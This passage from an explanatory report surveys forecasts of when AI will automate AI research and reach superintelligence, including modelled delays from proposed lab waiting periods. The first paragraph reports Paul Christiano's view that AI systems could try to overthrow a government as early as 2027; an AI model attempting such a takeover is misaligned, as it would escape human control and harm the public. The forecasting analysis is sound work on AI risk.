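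Paul Christiano's view was closer to the authors'. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method behind ChatGPT, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and that building AI as fast and easily as possible would make a takeover about as likely as not. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

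Christiano's alarm is notable because he had been known for arguing that AI would take off gradually, but it is not fully independent evidence. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about these risks as a small world and notes that Christiano is married to Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra had said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also called for far more and far better evidence.

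People outside this community have given later dates, though for broader milestones. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These milestones should arrive at about the same time, so the gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through. In late 2025, the aggregate forecast from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

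None of these dates directly contradicts an SAR in 2027, because an AI could take over AI research while still being worse at law or medicine than good lawyers or doctors. The academics' dates are much harder to reconcile with a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but the academics gave them three years before METR's report.

### What deliberate delays would change

The November forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, so a lab could make it wrong by waiting. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He suggested that the industry adopt a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

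The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much these measures would delay the milestones:

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

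The six-week pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the setback. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, so the training run can use what the company learns in the meantime.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI 2027 authors' latest takeoff model. In the simulation, a 60-day wait before using each new AI system delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. It is longer than a single wait because the lab has to wait again with each new system.

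Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain, and the model that produced them had just failed to predict the speedup at Anthropic. If the estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's measures would not cause the substantial slowdown that the November forecast excludes, and an SAR that would otherwise arrive in mid-2027 would still arrive that year.
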